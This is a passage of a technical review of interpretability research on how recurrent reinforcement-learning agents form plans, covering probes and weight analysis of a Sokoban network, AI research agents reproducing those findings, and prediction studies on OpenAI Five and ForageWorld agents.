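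The result also suggests how parts of the plan interact, because adding an arrow to the agent's planned path changed how it pushed a box. This edit was highly successful in the second layer. Writing the correct push directly into that layer worked no better than a random vector, but writing it into the third layer worked much better than the path edit did there. Bush and colleagues infer that the network checks for conflicts between its planned paths and pushes in the second layer or between the second and the third.

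Finally, they looked at when the arrows appear in training. They saved the network every million steps for the first 50 million, trained new probes for each version, and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five thinking steps but not without them. Versions with better probe scores gained more from thinking, as did versions whose arrows improved more over the 15 ticks. Both correlations fit the idea that thinking helps by improving the plan, but they are weaker evidence than the edits because almost everything about an agent improves early in training.

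### The same probes on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues object that most hand-made levels do not require long-term planning. They trained and tested their probes on hard Boxoban levels, which an agent cannot solve greedily, and left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. Their probes for directions took as input the full state of each square from all three layers. The probe for box directions predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

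Their edits raise the wanted label's score to a chosen value and also set the other labels' scores to zero. They report that they needed this more exact method to see causal effects on hard levels. Besides the two kinds of direction, they probed for which box the agent would move next and which target it would fill next.

| Probe | F1 (out of 100) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
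|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case column counts a box edit as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without creating an obvious dead end, such as pushing a box against a wall that it would later have to leave. Taufeeque and colleagues used this measure because box edits seemed to fail when they would have led to such dead ends. If the agent resists bad edits, part of the network must still be checking the plan. But three tries are also more likely to produce a success than one. If each try had an independent 49.3% chance, at least one of three would succeed about 87% of the time, which is more than the observed 82.5%. The best-case figure alone therefore does not show that dead ends explain the failures.

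The figure for agent direction is much lower than the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues achieved, but the experiments differ in several ways. Bush and colleagues edited a whole path at every step, in levels where both paths led to the same boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square at a time, in levels where the boxes largely dictate where the agent must walk. When Taufeeque and colleagues used a simple level of their own with two equally good paths, edits to agent direction did control which path the agent took. They conclude that the agent follows its plan for the boxes first and uses the arrows for its own path as secondary guidance.

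Of the four features probed, the next target is closest to what people would ordinarily call the agent's current goal. Its probe was the least accurate, and edits along that probe had the least effect.

The edits rarely had a lasting effect. In an almost empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used box edits to dictate the first four steps of a roundabout route, and the agent followed it. When they stopped editing at the fifth step, the agent switched to a shorter route. This happened in most cases where they had imposed a worse plan, but edits could permanently change the agent's choice between two equally valuable routes. Contradictory information left on the unedited squares may partly explain why the agent reverted. The network keeps revising the plan during play, and the revisions usually lead back to an efficient solution.

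### Larger boards

The DRC's recurrent layers can run on a board of any size, but its output head accepts only a flattened 10×10 grid. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the head with probes that predict the agent's next action from the last layer's state at each square. They pooled the predictions over the board and fitted the few pooling weights on 3,000 ordinary levels to match the original head's choices. The pooled predictions matched those choices 77.9% of the time on medium levels.

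They then tried the agent on a public collection of levels without retraining the recurrent layers. It solved 221 of the 486 levels that fit within 10×10, 38 of the 203 with one side longer than 10, and 64 of the 484 with both sides longer than 10. Some solved levels had three to four times the area of a training level, and one of them required 128 thinking steps. The new head only pools local predictions, so most of the planning must happen in the recurrent layers, and these did not simply memorize routes for a board of one size.

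However, in a series of easy but long zigzag levels, the agent solved every board up to 15×15 and failed on those 16×16 and larger, no matter how long it thought.

### Evaluation or repair

Bush and colleagues conclude that the network evaluates routes as it searches for a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that it does not explicitly search. They saw the arrows for a box change from one route to another, but found no sign that the network holds rival plans at the same time or has a mechanism for comparing them.

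They looked for such a mechanism with a probe trained to predict the critic's estimate of future reward. Given a whole layer, the probe explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance in the estimate. But it may just be counting arrows, because every step reduces the reward by 0.1 and the number of squares the agent has yet to step on therefore almost determines the remaining reward. The probe's accuracy is thus not strong evidence that the network stores the value of its plan. If the network assigned values to separate routes, we might expect to find them at particular squares. Probes given one square at a time explained only 41.0% to 79.2% of the variance, and the researchers found no pattern in their readings that matched different plans. They also took the weak correlation between thinking steps and the work done by A* as evidence against search.

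Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Suppose the network holds one draft plan, deletes parts that lead to dead ends and fills the gaps. Bush and colleagues could reasonably say that it evaluates its plan, because it changes the plan based on where the plan would lead. But it would not be searching as Taufeeque and colleagues define it, because it never ranks one plan against another.

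Much of the evidence fits this idea that the network keeps a single plan and repairs it. In the published examples, the network always rerouted around a new wall but sometimes ignored a new shortcut, which does not break the existing plan. Taufeeque and colleagues also describe a level in which the agent puts a box on a target, removes it to make room for a second box, and then keeps swapping the two indefinitely. A network that compared the outcomes of whole plans should be able to detect that this makes no progress. They say such failures are rare, though. The shorter route that the agent found once the edits stopped is also harder to explain as repair, because the roundabout route would have worked too.

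The hidden state may still contain a value that linear probes failed to find. The value might be spread over many squares or encoded in the strength of the arrows themselves. To demonstrate search, researchers would have to find two rival routes in the hidden state and whatever ranks them, then reverse the agent's choice by editing the ranking. A later study of the network's weights returned to the question.

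### Networks without a hidden state, and another game

Bush and colleagues repeated their experiments on a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers, which carries nothing from one move to the next. One-square probes could read both kinds of arrow from it. The box arrows became more accurate up to about the tenth block and the agent arrows up to about the sixteenth, as if the network planned the pushes first and then the walking between them. In two of the four levels they illustrated, a successful plan had formed by the tenth block. Edits with probe vectors at four times their usual strength also steered this agent, and worked best in the first block.

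Probes on the ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained gave similar results, with an F1 of 84.5 for box directions. The ResNet's arrows did not improve during the episode, as expected of a network without memory.

So a network can form a plan and act on it without recurrence, but it needs enough successive steps of computation. A ResNet gets these from its depth, and a DRC gets them by repeating its layers. Recurrence also lets the DRC keep its plan in the hidden state and, if the plan is unfinished, continue working on it at the next move. The DRC's ability to make plans comes from its weights.

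It is less clear how far the finding extends beyond Sokoban. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that a DRC, with its grid of state vectors, is particularly well suited to a game with local rules on a grid. They also trained one on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, and report preliminary probing results as evidence that it plans there too. Because the ghosts chase it, the agent cannot work out a whole solution from its own moves, as it can in Sokoban. But Mini PacMan is still played on a grid, so the result provides little evidence about agents in other kinds of environment.

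### A test for AI researchers

The Sokoban findings have since become a test of whether AI systems can do research by themselves. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, describe a system called Station, in which six AI agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. The agents received the game, a trained Sokoban player and the question of whether model-free agents form internal plans. They had no internet access and did not receive the original results. (Stephen Chung is also an author of the original paper.)

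Du and Chung divided those results into 11 findings: four about probing, four about how plans form and three about edits. Station recovered an average of 8.33 of them (75.8%) over three runs, and did best on the probing findings. Other AI research systems given the same question and a similar amount of experiment time recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. When Du and Chung removed the two mechanisms that encourage Station's agents to persist with a line of research, recovery fell to 57.9%. The drop was particularly large for the findings about edits, which build on earlier probing.

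A language model scored the reports. An author of the original paper checked six of them without knowing which system had produced each, and agreed with the model on 64 of 66 judgments. The AI agents' training data might have included the original paper, which appeared before their models did. But the other systems used the same models and recovered little, so recall of the paper probably does not explain most of Station's success. The result provides some reassurance that the probing findings do not depend on the original authors' particular choices.

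Station's agents did not find that plans grow both forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. This hardly counts against the claim, because they may never have looked at the arrows tick by tick. But the evidence for bidirectional search still comes mainly from the original pictures and the corridor levels.

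## How the Sokoban network's weights build a plan

A probe can show that the hidden state encodes a future push, but researchers have to look at the weights to learn how the network computed it. Probes alone had not been enough for Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024, but they judged their Sokoban agent small enough to study through its weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed the weights of the same DRC(3,3) network in *Interpreting learned search*, which appeared at ICLR 2026 under the new title *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

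Several automatic tools failed, including network pruning and automated circuit discovery, so the researchers did much of the work by hand. They inspected every channel of the layers' outputs, guessed what it marked, and traced the convolution kernels that link the channels. A kernel in these layers is a 3×3 grid of weights that computes a square's new value from the old values of that square and its neighbours. The network applies the same kernel at every square, so a pattern in a kernel is a rule for the whole board.

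### Channels that hold the moves

Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues sorted the 96 channels into seven groups.

| Group | Channels | What strong activity at a square marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box off this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will step off this square in the channel's direction |
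| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action, local | 4 | The agent's very next move, at the agent's own square |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The same move, copied to every square |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups are the path channels, 59 in all. If the box channel for "right" is strongly active at some square, the agent will push a box right when one stands there. The earlier probes had in effect been adding these channels together. (Some channels mark a move with a strongly negative number, and many of the maps sit a square or so away from the true position. The description below ignores both complications.)

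People who label channels by eye may see what they hope to see, so the researchers checked the labels with linear regressions. They first predicted each channel's activity from the present board alone, then added the agent's future moves as inputs. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity rose from 0.21 to 0.66 for box-movement channels and from 0.13 to 0.51 for agent-movement channels. For entity channels it rose only from 0.71 to 0.77, as expected if they just mark what is on the board. For the unlabelled channels it rose from 0.16 to 0.40, which suggests that they also contain some information about future moves.

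The researchers also tested which channels carry useful information over from earlier steps. They ran the network from a blank state on the previous observation and replaced the contents of some channels with the result, so that those channels held only what the network can compute from one look at the board. When they did this to the 59 path channels, the success rate on medium levels fell by 57.6%. When they did it to the other 37 channels, the rate fell by 10.5%. Because the path group is larger, they also tried a random 37 of the path channels, and the success rate still fell by 41.3%. Most of the useful carried state is therefore in the path channels, though the other channels hold enough to matter.

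The Sokoban agent depends little on the cell state, the LSTM's protected store. In Bakker's corridor, an LSTM needs the cell state to remember the road sign. In the Sokoban agent, replacing it with its average at the first tick of every step reduced success by only 21.3%, and doing the same to the forget gate reduced success by 2.7%. When the layers' outputs were replaced with their averages, the agent could not solve any level. The plan persists mainly because each tick's outputs feed into the next tick through the kernels, which continually rebuild it.

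### From the plan to a move

The network plans for the boxes first. To push a box down, the agent must step down from the square above it, so some kernels copy the box-down map into an agent-down map, shifted up by one square. The agent channels also have their own kernels, which extend a walking route from the agent to the box.

Four local next-action channels then pick out the move that starts at the agent's current square, partly by subtracting the box maps from the agent maps. The network takes each channel's maximum over the board and copies it to every square, and the output head reads the action from these values.

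The researchers tested the labels by editing channels at 10,000 moments of play and counting how often the agent switched to the action the edit was meant to produce.

| Channels edited | Edits that worked |
|---|---|
| Next action, pooled | 99.7% |
| Next action, local | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |

The first two figures are unsurprising, since these channels lie just before the output. The box-movement figure is better evidence about the plan. It is slightly above the 82.5% achieved by edits with the earlier box probe under the same lenient count, in which success with any of the alternative directions was enough. The improvement for agent movement was much larger, from 20.7% to 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues think 53.2% is still low because the agent channels affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box,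 and they did not restrict the test to those moments.

### How a route grows

The pictures that Bush and colleagues drew showed chains of arrows growing from boxes and from targets. The weights contain the machinery for both.

The chains start in the encoder. Its two convolutional layers have no nonlinearity between them, so the researchers could combine them with the kernel that feeds each gate into a single 9×9 kernel that applies directly to the picture of the board. In the kernels for the box-right channels, a box excites squares to its right, and a target excites squares to its left. The other directions work the same way. These kernels are weights, so they are identical in every level. They encode the fact that routes run from boxes to targets, and the hidden state receives only the beginnings of routes for the current level.

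Two types of kernel then lengthen the chains. *Linear* extension kernels continue a chain in its own direction, forwards or backwards, and *turn* extension kernels pass activity to a channel for a different direction. Leaving out the gates and the division into layers, the scheme looks roughly like this, where a(s, d) is the activity at square s for pushes in direction d:

new a(s, d) = w · a(s, d)
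  + L · [a(s−d, d) + a(s+d, d)]
  + T · Σₑ [a(s−e, e) + a(s+d, e)]
  − K · Σₖ a(s, k)
  + b(s, d)

Here s+d is the next square in direction d and s−d the previous one. The letter e runs over the two directions at right angles to d, and k over all three other directions. The lines do the following:

- The first keeps some of the old activity.
- The second extends a straight route. If the agent pushes a box right off the square to the left, the box lands on s and can go further right. Likewise, if the plan has a box leaving the square on the right, something must first bring it there, and a push right off s would do so.
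- The third applies the same reasoning to routes with a corner.
- The fourth makes directions compete at a square.
- The last adds what the encoder and the entity channels supply, which is positive near boxes and targets and negative at obstacles.

The linear kernels are stronger than the turn kernels, so a chain turns mainly where it can no longer go straight. Without negative input, the extension kernels would also extend a route into walls or past its target. In one example, a finished box-right route spread onto the squares of the box and the target, and negative input from the encoder and the target channels cancelled the spread.

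Averaged over channels, the learned kernels clearly show the straight and turning patterns. But when Taufeeque and colleagues displayed all the individual kernels between box-down channels, most did not match the formula's idealized pattern. The plan presumably depends on many rough copies of the rule acting together. Having several channels per direction also speeds up planning, because each layer can advance a chain by another square.

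If routes grow by about one square per layer, a network with fewer layers should start with shorter routes. Anokhin and colleagues found something like this in similar agents they trained, which run through their layers once per move. They applied the probes of Bush and colleagues to a four-layer agent and a two-layer agent, and measured the share of each agent's future moves that the probes recovered, with precision held at about 93%. The share was higher at first in the four-layer agent, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves. The two agents played almost equally well.

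### Two equally good routes

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally long routes for a box to reach its target, one going down and then right, the other going right and then down. They used it to see how the network chooses between them.

The version below is a toy. Its layout and weights are invented for illustration, and only the order of events follows the real network.

| | | |
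|---|---|---|
| **box** | A | B |
| C | wall | E |
| F | G | **target** |

Set L = 0.3, T = 0.1 and K = 1. Let w be 1.1 for down and 1.0 for right, a slight advantage for down. The input b is 0.4 for the two pushes off the box's square and for the two pushes that would put a box on the target. Walls hold all pushes outside the two routes at zero, and activity stays between −1 and 1. Starting from a blank state and updating every square at once gives:

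| Push | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down off the box's square | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Down off C | 0 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Right off F | 0 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right off G | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right off the box's square | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.22 | −0.13 |
| Right off A | 0 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
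| Down off B | 0 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Down off E | 0.40 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the first update, only the ends of the two routes are active, two at the box and two at the target. At the second, each end passes activity to its neighbour, so both routes are already complete, though weakly active. For example, the push down off C gets 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12 from the push above it.

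The box's square is the only place where the two routes compete. At the second update, the push down is worth 1.1 × 0.40 − 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.44 and the push right is worth 0.40. That small lead grows because the stronger push subtracts more from the weaker one than it loses in return. By the sixth update, the push right has dropped below zero. Its negative value then starts to wear away the push after it, so "right off A" peaks at the seventh update and is negative by the thirteenth. (The toy has nothing to clear the last part of the losing route, next to the target.)

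In the real network, both routes were visible by the second tick, with similar activity for down and right at the box's square. Down was dominant there by the sixth tick, though the network kept extending the routes elsewhere until about the eighth. As in the toy, down prevailed because the kernel that links the down channels to themselves is slightly stronger than the one for right.

Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. To test it, they set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, and both routes then stayed active. The toy behaves the same way with K = 0. Both pushes off the box's square reach 1 at the third update, so the network does not choose between them.

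### Backing out of a dead end

Competition between directions doesn't help if the stronger route is a dead end. The network gets out of it with the same extension kernels, because they spread negative activity along a route just as well as positive activity.

The clearest example is a 20×20 level in which a chain grew backwards from the target. At one junction it could continue straight up or turn. Straight extension is stronger, so the chain continued up to a wall, turned, and reached a second wall, where the output gate became strongly negative. (This network's output gate ranges from −1 to 1, not from 0 to 1 as in the usual LSTM.) The newest squares of a backward chain come first in the box's route, so the *forward* kernels carried the negative activity from the second wall back towards the junction. As the upward path weakened there, the alternative path became active and extended until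 it met the chain coming from the box, completing a valid route.

The researchers then forced the activity near the second wall to be positive. The network did not retreat, and the plan ran through the wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the edit over 512 levels, at moments when the activity for a planned push fell by more than half in a single step after the activity at a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the negative activity positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but in only 48.9% of cases in short-term channels. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activity in short-term channels, such as competition between directions and avoiding pushes that would make the level unsolvable. This is plausible, but they did not test it by filtering out those cases.

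*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler case that the Sokoban work grew out of. A recurrent convolutional network trained on 9×9 mazes, with the correct paths as labels, also solved a 33×33 maze. Pictures of its successive outputs suggest that it spreads positive marks from the start and the goal and negative marks from dead ends. Once all but one of the branches at a junction have been filled, it passes on a positive mark if any of the filled branches is positive. Only one path joins any two places in these mazes, so the network never has to choose between two good routes.

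### Two boxes on one square

Competition between directions also causes a problem when the agent must push one box right off a square and later push another box down off the same square. Both pushes belong in the plan, but the stronger one would suppress the weaker one.

The network avoids this by keeping separate channels for near and distant moves. Seven of the 20 box-movement channels are *long-term*, and they do not take part in the competition. The short-term channels predict box moves over roughly the next 10 steps and the long-term channels those from about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Together they predict moves with an AUC above 95% up to 50 steps in advance. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen square where the move will happen has higher activity than a randomly chosen square where it will not.)

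In the example, the sequence of events is as follows:

1. While the first box is still on its way, the short-term "right" channel and the long-term "down" channel are both active at the shared square.
2. The long-term channel keeps sending activity to the short-term "down" channel. But the short-term "right" channel sends that channel's input gate a strongly negative signal, which holds the gate nearly shut.
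3. The agent pushes the first box right. The next observation shows the box and the agent in their new positions, and encoder kernels with the opposite sign erase the completed push from the plan.
4. With "right" gone, nothing holds the gate shut. The short-term "down" channel becomes active, and the plan for the second box is ready to carry out.

Taufeeque and colleagues saw this pattern in activity averaged over many squares where a push in one direction came before a push in another. After the handover, the long-term activity declined for most directions, but not for up.

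So the hidden state contains some of the order of the moves, which the earlier box probes did not capture. Some of this order comes from the separation between near and distant moves, and some from the way each completed push releases the next. The long-term activity matches the everyday idea of a plan better than anything else in this network. It represents a push the agent will make much later, has no immediate effect on the action, and persists while the agent does something else at the same square.

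### Strengthening the kernels

The mechanism also explains why the agent fails on large boards. If each extension passes on slightly less activity than it receives, activity fades along long routes. To use invented numbers, if a chain keeps 80% of its activity per square, about 4% (0.8¹⁵) remains after 15 squares. If the kernels were 1.2 times as strong, the chain would keep 96% per square, and 54% would remain.

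Taufeeque and colleagues found that routes in a 40×40 level faded after 10 to 15 squares, which is about as far as the network needed to plan on its 10×10 training boards. They then multiplied by 1.2 all the kernels through which the layers' outputs update the state. With no further training, the agent solved the zigzag levels up to 25×25, whereas before it had failed at 16×16 and above. It also solved the dead-end level at 40×40, whereas before it had solved only the 20×20 version.

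A factor of 1.4 was too large. On the 40×40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop it could not back out of, and activity on other squares changed chaotically. In the invented example, 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12, so any stray activity would grow as it spread.

This is good evidence for the account, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict an improvement. However, the change was not specific to the plan. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, so other recurrent channels must also help sustain long routes.

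### Part of a model of the game

A planning program normally contains a transition model, a rule that gives the next state of the game for any state and action. The DRC has no built-in transition model, but its extension kernels encode part of one, namely that a push moves a box one square in the direction of the push. The negative input at obstacles encodes that a box cannot enter a wall, and the encoder kernels that erase completed pushes keep the plan consistent with the current board.

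*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* says that the kernels represent "part of a learned transition model". They are only part of one because the network never builds the whole position that would follow a push. It treats each box separately, whereas an ordinary search program would work out where every box and the agent stood after each move.

It is also different from what researchers often mean by a world model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose criteria for how a network represents the present state of the world, and leave the effects of actions to future work. Their criteria also exclude facts that an equally simple function could read from the input. A map of the targets in the DRC's entity channels would probably fail that condition, because the targets are visible in the observation. The DRC mostly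 had to learn what pushes do, which these criteria don't cover.

### A value without the step penalty

Planning programs also need a value function, which estimates how good a position or a plan is. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that path activity serves as this function. It rises along routes that connect, falls along routes that run into obstacles, and determines which direction prevails at a square. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, more cautiously call it "sort of a value function", and the abstract of the published version does not mention one.

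Path activity does not measure expected reward. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so a value function learned from reward should rank a route of 7 squares above one of 13. To test this for path activity, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes of those lengths into the starting state of a hand-made level. When each route lacked its last two squares, both reached the target and the longer one won, because it extended in a straight line and so arrived with more activity. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, the shorter route won.

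The network thus favours whichever route connects first, which is normally the shorter one because chains grow square by square. Breadth-first search, a standard method that explores outwards one step at a time, also finds shortest paths without comparing their lengths. The agent therefore behaves as if its plans took the step penalty into account, although the path activity does not represent the penalty. The critic's estimate does appear to include it.

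These results bear on the earlier dispute about whether the network searches. At least for a single box, the network can hold two alternative routes and settle on one. The last experiment reversed this choice by changing how far each route had progressed. But the routes compete only through their activity at one square, and the network does not add up the consequences of two complete solutions in making this comparison. Such competition might also explain why the agent sometimes ignored a newly opened shortcut, because the existing route may already have been strong enough to suppress a new one.

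The researchers also present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, but whether it is one depends on what counts as having its own objective.

### Gaps in the account

The 21 unlabelled channels are the most obvious gap in this account. They seem to matter more on difficult levels. Taufeeque and colleagues, who call them heuristics, are confident that they affect the action only through the short-term path channels, because several path channels predict the next action with an AUC above 99%. But the AUC measures only how well the path channels predict the action. Even if the unlabelled channels do act only through the path channels, they could still help decide which route the network chooses, which is where a preference between outcomes would have its effect.

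The researchers also do not know what makes the agent switch between boxes. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves on to another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Nor can they explain why chains tend to head towards boxes and targets within 10 to 15 squares, when the extension kernels alone would spread them more widely. A slight change to the shape of an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

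The detailed analysis covers a single trained DRC(3,3). The researchers are fairly confident that other DRC(3,3) networks trained on Sokoban learn the same algorithm, since separately trained ones perform alike and all benefit from thinking time. They don't claim this for other designs or other games. Much of the mechanism relies on a state laid out like the board, with the same kernels linking neighbouring squares everywhere. An agent whose hidden state is one flat vector would have to store and extend a route in some other way.

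## Signs of plans in agents for Dota 2, foraging and changing mazes

Researchers have also reported signs of planning in recurrent agents in three less predictable environments: the video game Dota 2, a simulated wilderness with food and predators, and mazes whose doors open and close. Most of the evidence is that the hidden state predicts something about the agent's future. The researchers did not test whether editing the hidden state changes the agent's behaviour to match, as it did for the Sokoban agent.

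But an agent's future position can be predictable even if the agent has no plan. It may keep moving in the same direction, do what it always does in that kind of place, or have only one sensible place to go. Whether an experiment rules out these explanations depends largely on its baseline.

| Agent | What researchers measured | How far ahead | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | How well the hidden state predicts attacks on buildings | 30 to 90 seconds | Earlier versions of the same agent |
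| ForageWorld agents | How well the hidden state predicts the agent's position | 50 to 100 steps | The agent's average displacement |
| HRM-Agent (mazes) | How quickly the state settles before each move | No later moves predicted | An agent that starts every move from a fresh state |

### Attacks in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. OpenAI Five played with five copies of one network, one for each character, or "hero". The copies shared their weights, but each had its own hidden state, in an LSTM with 4,096 units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019.

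A Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 time steps, and OpenAI Five's network has no separate layer for choosing subgoals. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) asked what kept the agent's actions consistent over minutes. They guessed that the LSTM's memory did, and that it should therefore contain information about future plans.

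To test this, they trained small networks, called hidden state decoders, to predict events from the LSTM's hidden state. The events included the destruction of an enemy building with the hero's help (a "team objective"), the loss of one of the team's own buildings (an "enemy objective"), kills, deaths, and arrivals at places on the map. For most of these, the decoder learned to output a number that rises as the event approaches:

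yₜ = max(γ · yₜ₊₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is 1 just before the event and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The agent takes 7.5 steps per second, so the correct output is about 0.47 when the event is 90 seconds away, 0.61 at 60 seconds and 0.78 at 30 seconds. The training data came in 34-second slices, and the event often happened after the slice ended. When it did, the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice replaced the missing label, much as a critic learns from its own later estimates. Training the decoders did not change the agent.

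Raiman and colleagues converted the outputs into yes-or-no predictions and tested them on 1,000 games the system played against itself. Across versions of the agent from different points in training, F1 and recall ranged roughly from 0.60 to 0.85 and from 0.4 to 0.9, respectively. Later versions generally allowed better and earlier predictions. The researchers concluded that the agent plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. This was an early result, since previous researchers had mostly used such decoders to read the present state of a game.

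In the first game against OG, for example, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to attack. By then they also predicted attacks on towers inside the enemy base, which followed 29 seconds later.

However, the decoders also predicted events that the agent could not have planned. They forecast the loss of the team's own buildings, and these forecasts kept improving until the end of training, whereas forecasts of the team's attacks peaked less than a fifth of the way through. They also forecast heroes' deaths, and in one case wrongly predicted the death of a hero who narrowly escaped. The hidden state evidently contains much information about how the game is going, and this alone may be enough to predict the team's attacks.

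Berner and colleagues ask whether their Dota 2 agent plans to attack a tower or opportunistically does as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. In one example, two heroes attacked a tower and the predicted chance that they would help destroy it rose, then fell to zero when human opponents chased them away. Berner and colleagues describe this as a change of plan, but a spectator who knew nothing of the agent's plans would have changed their forecast in the same way after seeing the heroes run.

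The training method could also produce an agent that looks far-sighted without storing a plan. It gave substantial weight to rewards up to about 14 minutes away, but backpropagated errors through the hidden state over only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, at a time. Such an agent can learn which situations tend to lead to a win and move towards them, deciding afresh at each step.

The obvious control is a decoder trained only on the observations. OpenAI Five receives about 16,000 numbers at each step, including the positions of visible units, their health over the last 16 steps, whether they are attacking, and the hero's own previous action. A small network might forecast many attacks from these alone. Raiman and colleagues did not report this comparison. Their plot of how early the decoders could predict an event includes the agent from the start of training. The lowest F1 for any version of the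 agent was about 0.6, so some of the accuracy probably does not depend on anything like a learned plan.

A more informative test would be to edit the heroes' hidden states until the decoders predicted an attack on a different tower, and then see whether the heroes went there. Nobody appears to have tried this with OpenAI Five.

### Predictability without a plan

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested whether information from inside a Sokoban agent helps predict its actions. They trained a network to predict the agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. The baseline network saw the current board and the agent's current action. They then added information from inside the agent and measured the improvement.

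For MuZero, an agent that searches with a learned model of the game, adding the line of play that its search had explored most raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. For a DRC, adding the hidden state at every tick improved accuracy moderately. But adding activations from the final convolutional layer also improved accuracy moderately for an agent classed as non-planning, a convolutional network trained with an actor-critic method called IMPALA.

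Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain plans, or may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw picture. The second explanation would apply to almost any competent network. If it is right, even a decoder that beats the observation baseline does not show that the agent has a plan.

Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue and predicted whether the agent would step on it within five steps. The internal activations of the DRC and IMPALA agents did not improve this prediction. The researchers suggest that the agents may have ignored the colour because it did not affect reward. A plan for the agent's own path could still have improved the prediction, so the result is some evidence against a plan that can be read from these agents' activations.

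The comparison between the two agents has two weaknesses. The IMPALA agent was classed as non-planning partly because such agents usually play planning games badly, but Bush and colleagues later found a usable plan in a memoryless ResNet. The DRC had trained for only 25 million steps, a tenth as long as the DRC that Bush and colleagues probed, so its plans may have been poor.

A stored plan does not always make an agent's actions easy to predict. The Sokoban agent's hidden state gave little help in predicting its later actions because, as Bush and colleagues explain, it is usually unclear which of its planned paths the agent will follow next.

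Beating a baseline shows only that the information is easier to extract from the hidden state than from the history of observations and actions. An ordinary recurrent network computes its hidden state from that history, so a decoder with the whole history and unlimited computing power could work out the hidden state and predict everything that can be predicted from it. Editing the hidden state avoids this limit because it makes the state differ from what the history would have produced.

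### Foraging from memory

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, an environment in which an agent must find food and water, avoid predators and get enough sleep. The arena is a 96×96 grid, but the agent sees only the 9×11 squares around it. Its food is cows, which live in patches. Each patch runs low as the agent eats, so the agent has to leave and come back later. At each step it earns 0.5 if its health, food, drink and energy are all above half their maximum, and 0.2 less for each one that is below. After it dies it starts again in a new arena, so its weights cannot contain the locations of the patches.

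The main agents used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, with a hidden state of 512 numbers. They explored a new arena in widening loops around the starting point, then travelled directly between patches they had found. Agents without recurrence often got stuck in local loops and died much sooner. Across 7,978 choices of which patch to revisit, the two strongest influences were how recently the agent had been there and how many cows it had seen. The hidden state therefore almost certainly stores something about past patches.

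To look for plans, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted linear decoders to predict the agent's past and future positions relative to where it had started. They fitted the decoders on the first three quarters of each episode and tested them on the last quarter. The decoders outperformed a baseline built from the agent's average displacement when predicting positions up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. In a later article, also called *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) describe the future predictions as "a strong indicator of planning".

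That seems too strong, because the agent's *present* position may account for much of the result. Let x be the agent's distance east of its starting point, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and let ρ be the correlation between its values Δ steps apart. The best linear prediction of the later position from the present one, and its typical error, are

prediction of xₜ₊Δ = ρ · xₜ

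error = σ · √(1 − ρ²)

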